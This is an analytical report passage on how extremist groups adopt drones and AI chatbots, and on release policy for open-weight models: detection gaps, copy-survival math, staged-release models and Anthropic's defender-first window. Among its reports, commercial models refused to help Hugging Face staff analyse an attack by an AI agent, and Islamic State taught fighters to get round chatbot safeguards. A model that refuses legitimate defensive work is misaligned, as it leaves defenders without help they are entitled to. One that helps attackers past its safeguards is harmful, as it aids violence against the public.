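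At $500 each, 180 practice drones would cost $90,000, less than the highest black-market price for a single Stinger. This price gap may be the biggest practical difference between the two weapons, because an armed group can afford to let a pilot crash dozens of drones while learning.

Once a few people have drone skills, they can teach others. The Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its branches in the region, according to UN experts cited by Reuters. Lyammouri and Milnes find that when one group gains a new capability, another can now gain it in as little as two months. They classed about 71 percent of operators as basic in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025.

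Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, not of ability, probably now prevents more damaging attacks. JNIM's preference for reusable drones that drop a bomb and return fits this. Ukraine, by comparison, made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and no Sahel group has an industry or a state sponsor that could supply anything similar. But a shortage of pilots would look much the same from outside. The FLA released video of only four drone strikes from a large offensive in April 2026, which Lyammouri and Milnes attribute to too few operators as well as too little equipment.

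A lack of skill seems to have been the main obstacle at first, and the number of drones became more important later. Neither has much to do with access to code.

### Why drones spread faster than missiles

Portable missiles spread slowly after Libya's ruler gave away the first Strelas. Three decades later, Hunter counted at most 27 groups worldwide that had them. Drones spread faster in Colombia, going from one recorded attack to use by nearly all major armed groups in about two years.

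Missile researchers mostly count the groups that hold missiles, while drone researchers mostly count attacks. A typical drone attack also does much less damage than a missile that hits an aircraft. Satellite pictures taken after the Gao attack, for example, showed no major damage to the airport. But these differences are not nearly large enough to explain the gap in how quickly the two weapons spread.

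Commercial supply explains most of the spread of drones to armed groups. Rebels get missiles because a government chooses to supply them or fails to prevent it, but they can buy quadcopters from shops that sell the same models to photographers and farmers. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, blames porous borders and weak controls on imports of commercial drones. Stricter controls might have helped, but customs officers would have had to identify a few hundred dangerous purchases within a very large legal trade.

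Weapons that only states supply are still rare among armed groups. Only three groups have ballistic missiles, and Siemon Wezeman of SIPRI told Business Standard that the number is small because the missiles have to come from a state. The Houthis' long-range drones are a similar case, since a group without a patron like Iran would find them much harder to get than a quadcopter.

Companies and governments have tried to restrict commercial drones. In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, used a software update to program its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The update did not affect other brands or home-built aircraft. China tightened its export rules for drones in September 2023, the month of JNIM's first drone attack. Attacks have multiplied since then, though there might have been more without the rules.

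Developers offer open-weight models to everybody, as sellers do with hobby drones, so an armed group can get one anonymously. However, free autopilots were available for years before the Sahel groups used armed drones, so armed groups may not be quick to use a published model in an attack either. A chatbot could shorten that delay because, unlike an autopilot, it can teach them some of the skills they lack. Some former fighters say they have already used chatbots in this way.

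### How extremists use language models

The best-documented use is propaganda. CSIS reports that the Islamic State's Afghan branch has run AI courses for its media workers since 2023. The branch also used AI to make fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. At least one group linked to al-Qaeda has offered workshops on AI imagery. CSIS also thinks AI has made translation dramatically easier, which helps movements that recruit in many languages. The propaganda may not work, however, because most people who see extremist material reject it.

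The English-language magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch encourages supporters to use chatbots for research but warns them not to share sensitive information, according to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026). A later Islamic State manual gives similar advice and recommends a privacy-focused assistant, according to New Kerala's *Islamic State Issues AI Safety Guide to Evade Surveillance by Security Agencies* (2026). The manual calls AI use a religious obligation, although the group had earlier considered it un-Islamic. In December 2025, militant groups were still experimenting with AI and unsure what to do with it, according to Fortune (2025).

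Fewer cases involve attack planning. According to CSIS, Indian investigators say the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives. He could apparently learn from ordinary videos too, so it is hard to say how much ChatGPT added.

| Case | Reported use | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's Afghan branch | Fake news bulletins | Not named |
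| The same branch's magazine | Advice to use chatbots for research and propaganda | Chatbots in general |
| Delhi bombing suspect | Research on explosives | ChatGPT, closed |
| Boko Haram's two factions | Planning, weapons support, security, reviews of past attacks | Mostly closed |

The last and by far the most detailed case comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026) by Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University.

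### The Boko Haram interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both factions of the group, one of which is ISWAP. Juelich had been researching the group for almost a decade, which helped to win their trust, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

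The former members described organised use of AI. Both factions had dedicated AI units and trained their people to use chatbots, Juelich told AFP in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The Islamic State had taught some of the commanders how to get round safeguards, so foreign trainers spread knowledge of AI much as they spread drone skills. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that fighters also asked chatbots about captured weapons and how to improve their drone attacks. One former ISWAP member said AI had changed how the group organised its raids.

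One former fighter said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." This explains why a fighter would want to ask a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the answers were accurate. Chatbots make mistakes, and interviews with surviving fighters leave out anyone killed by a wrong answer.

The study is strong evidence that the groups used AI, because many people from two rival factions described it and Juelich did not have to rely on what the groups chose to post online. The study is weaker evidence about what difference AI made. Former members may exaggerate, or credit AI with changes that commanders would have made anyway, and nobody has compared the factions' attacks before and after they adopted it.

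Accounts of the study also differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they were describing models far weaker than those of 2026, regardless of the interview dates.

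The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) calls the tools "mostly closed". The exceptions are DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, and Meta AI, whose underlying models Meta had published at that time. But the fighters seem to have used both as ordinary chatbots on the companies' servers. If so, the companies had as much control over this use as they would with a closed model.

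CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers only modestly more competent, because it cannot replace trust, money or experience. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". These views can both be true, since a group can adopt a tool quickly and still gain only a little from it.

### What misuse reports miss

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a tracker with more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. These figures do not show that AI caused the deaths, because some of the attackers would probably have killed people without it.

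The tracker can include only cases that have been discovered and made public. With a hosted model, the developer may notice a suspicious conversation, or the police may obtain the records after an attack. When someone downloads a model and runs it offline, the developer has no record of the conversations. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns that early planning with such models is hard to observe. The police may still find the model on a seized computer, but usually only after they have identified a suspect some other way.

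Unequal detection rates can badly distort the comparison between open and closed models. Suppose that 100 attackers use hosted chatbots and another 100 use downloaded models. If investigators discover 20 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, hosted chatbots will account for 20 of the 22 known cases, or 91 percent, even though equal numbers of attackers used each kind of model. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

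Juelich's interviews did not depend on company logs, so a former fighter could have described a downloaded model as easily as ChatGPT. The interviewees still described mostly closed services, which means the small number of known cases with downloaded models is probably not just a result of poor detection, at least up to 2024. Hosted chatbots were better then, and they worked on a phone. The Islamic State's own manual also suggests this, since it recommends a more private assistant to worried supporters instead of running a model themselves.

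That preference could change as small models improve or companies block more accounts. The public record would be slow to show the change, because users who moved from hosted chatbots to downloaded models would be harder to detect. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that safeguards were working, or that the most careful users had switched to downloaded models. *Beyond the Binary* argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

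Logs are also useful only if someone acts on them. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, one shooter allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended it. The developer of a downloaded model would not have received the warning that OpenAI had.

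Police could partly fill the gap by publishing which models they find on seized devices and whether suspects ran them offline. A model file would reveal less about its supplier than a missile's serial number does, but it would at least show that someone had chosen a downloaded model over a chatbot.

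## Models of how missiles and copied files spread

Recovering 95 percent of a stock of missiles removes most of the danger, but deleting 99 percent of the copies of a file may remove almost none, because people can make new copies from those that remain.

### The stock of missiles

Missiles outside government control follow a simple equation:

missiles left = diverted − recovered − fired − decayed

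American operatives in Somalia bought back 41 of an estimated 43 missiles. That left at most two shots, or none if the remaining missiles were the ones fired near Mombasa. If every missile worked and each shot had the 19 to 53 percent chance of a hit published for first-generation missiles, 43 missiles would have brought down 8 to 23 aircraft on average, and two would have brought down about one at most. Even a partial buyback helps, because each missile recovered reduces the danger by the same amount.

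New supplies can undo a buyback. Suppose armed groups in a region gain 20 missiles a year and lose a tenth of their stock each year to firing and decay. The stock settles at 200, where gains and losses are equal. Buying back 100 halves the stock at once, but about seven years later it is back to 150. Cutting the inflow to 10 a year instead takes longer to work, but the stock eventually settles at 100.

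### The chance that one copy survives

For a file, whether any copy survives matters much more than how many copies there are. If n people hold a copy and each independently deletes it with probability p, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − p^n.

| Holders | Survival if each deletes with 99% probability | Survival if each deletes with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
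| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If each of 1,000 holders has a 99 percent chance of complying and deleting its copy, about ten copies survive on average, and any one of them can restore the full supply. Each holder's probability of deleting would have to be about 99.93 percent to give even a 50 percent chance of removing every copy.

The formula assumes that holders decide independently and are all equally likely to delete the file. Real holders differ, which makes the file more likely to survive. If 990 people are certain to delete it and ten are certain to keep it, the average probability of deletion is still 99 percent, but the file is guaranteed to survive. Common control makes survival less likely. A company with copies on 1,000 machines counts as one holder if one administrator can wipe them all, which is why a leak to a single known partner is still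 worth pursuing. The formula also assumes that nobody makes new copies during the deletion.

A surviving copy is not always dangerous. If only one holder in a hundred has the hardware to run the model, and the others won't pass it on, the chance that a copy survives with someone who can run it falls to 9.5 percent. This protection weakens as running costs fall. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

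Defences against an old model also improve, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on an annual data breach report, says that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, but had fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. A hacking model would therefore become less useful quickly against some targets and slowly against others, and attackers could still use it to look for new flaws.

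The formula is a poor guide to casual misuse. If 95 percent of would-be users never look beyond the main hosting sites, removing a model from those sites cuts the number of users by 95 percent, even though copies survive elsewhere.

### Whom a restriction delays

A developer who has not yet released a model faces a different question, which is how much it gains by waiting. Commey compares four choices:

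- keeping the model under controlled access
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards
- publishing them at once with almost none

Three kinds of actor respond. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute, such as stolen weights, access bought through an intermediary or a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. Among non-state actors, a state-backed militia would usually be a sophisticated attacker and a lone attacker an opportunistic one, while insurgents could be either.

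Each policy's score is its benefits over time minus its harms and a one-time loss for weights that nobody can recall. Later years count for less. Harm grows disproportionately as the gap widens between what attackers and defenders can do. Commey's starting values are illustrative.

| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Average time for sophisticated attackers to get a substitute | 1.05 years |
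| Average time for excluded defenders to get one | 1.43 years |
| Average time for selected defenders to turn early access into protection | 0.4 years |
| Defenders reached by controlled access, compared with open release | 18% |
| Defenders reached by a defender-first window, compared with open release | 48% |
| Opportunistic misuse that removable safeguards deter | 62% |

The main result is that if sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model faster than defenders do, withholding it gives the attackers more time with the capability than the defenders. With these values, the chance of having a substitute after one year is 61 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Immediate release would raise each group's chance of having the capability to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

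An incident in July 2026 shows how a restriction can delay defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. Commey warns that one incident cannot show how often this happens.

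Despite this result, controlled access can still be better than release. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes to the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. If these attackers would do enough harm, or if the loss from being unable to recall the weights is large enough, controlled access is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Release also helps attackers more than defenders if defenders already find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders. Even when defenders are slower, release can help attackers more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

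By contrast, if a state already has an equivalent model, withholding another does not weaken that state or a militia it supplies, but it may leave defenders without a tool. Controlled access is then justified only by the other misuse it prevents.

With Commey's starting values, a defender-first window ranks narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and controlled access ranks third. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years, so the length means little. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, safeguarded release ranked first in 43.6 percent, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and release with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of values, controlled access ranked first in 32.3 percent of cases, almost as many as safeguarded release.

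### What six months are worth

A delay protects people only if they do something with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes the work as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. For a defender-first window, Commey gives the chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

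m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years. Each rate is one divided by the average time in years, so Commey's starting values are m = 2.5 and s = 0.95. For a six-month window (t = 0.5), the chance is 60 percent.

This figure is also the share of dangerous exposure that the window removes, if defenders work at the same speed with or without it. If the developer released the model at once, attackers would have it for 4.8 months before the average organisation's protection was ready. A six-month head start for defenders would reduce that to 1.9 months.

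| Average time defenders need | Exposure if released at once | Exposure after a six-month head start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 1.9 months | 60% |
| Four years | 48 months | 43.5 months | 9% |
| They never deploy protection | No end | No end, but starts later | None in the long run |

A delay that defenders don't use still has some value because it postpones attacks, but the attacks then arrive at full strength. A longer window cannot fully make up for slow work, because attackers keep looking for substitutes. Even with an endless window, defenders who need four years have only a 21 percent chance of finishing before attackers find one.

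Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) also find that a head start helps. *The Oracle's Gambit* models a race between attackers and defenders over individual software flaws. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a published fix. Defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, then wait for users to install it. Each side tries one step a week, and a more capable AI model makes each step more likely to succeed.

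With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attackers would need an estimated seven weeks on average to build an exploit for a flaw they discovered themselves, while defenders would need about ten weeks to ship a fix. If only the attackers were limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they would need nearly twelve weeks, so defenders would usually finish first. Giving both sides the new model speeds both up but leaves defenders behind, and withholding it from both gives defenders no advantage either.

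Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. But they assume that attackers cannot get an equivalent model during the window. Open-weight models have recently trailed by four to seven months in hacking, so some attackers might catch up before the window ended.

### How defenders used a real head start

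Anthropic tried a defender-first window in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first weeks, says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model. By July, partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Nobody has published how many of those flaws the partners fixed.

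Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on its public dashboard and reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. It knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported. Anthropic had said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that nobody has patched.

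These numbers provide a rough check on Commey's starting values. If the typical report was three months old, which is a guess, one fix for every eight reports implies an average wait of nearly two years for a fix. Commey's formula then gives a six-month window a 19 percent chance of success instead of 60 percent. The true chance could be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports were wrong. It could be lower, because users still have to install each fix.

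Even the number of fixes is in dispute. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard in September but only 202 in its detailed ledger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reported that the ledger's count had reached 217 by November. VulnCheck also tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or most may have been of little use to attackers.

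The head start therefore seems to have helped Mozilla a lot, since it could repair its own product, but to have helped overstretched volunteers much less. Having more people to check and fix flaws would probably have helped the volunteers more than extra months would.

### Which numbers are measured

| Quantity | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles delivered and recovered in Somalia | Known to within a few missiles | Reports of the deliveries and the buyback |
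| Number of people holding a published model, and how likely each is to delete it | Guess | None |
| How far open-weight models trail in hacking | Measured | AISI's tests |
| Time for attackers to get a usable substitute | Guess | Commey's starting value |
| Time for organisations to install fixes | Measured | 43-day median in the breach report, 63-day average used by Landolt and colleagues |
| Time from early access to working protection | Partly measured | Anthropic's counts of reports and fixes |
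| Weekly chance that an AI model helps with each step | Estimated by AI | Five expert roles played by one OpenAI model |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers, and loss from unrecallable weights | Guess | Commey's starting values |

AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, but attackers can need more or less time than that to get a substitute. A group that steals weights or buys access to a hosted model could have the capability sooner, while one that lacks hardware or skill could get it much later or never.

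Among Commey's 2,048 combinations of guesses, controlled access came out best 2.5 percent of the time in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. The share varied less with how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. Commey's choice therefore depends heavily on how much harm would be done by people who could use a powerful model only if somebody published it, which nobody has measured.
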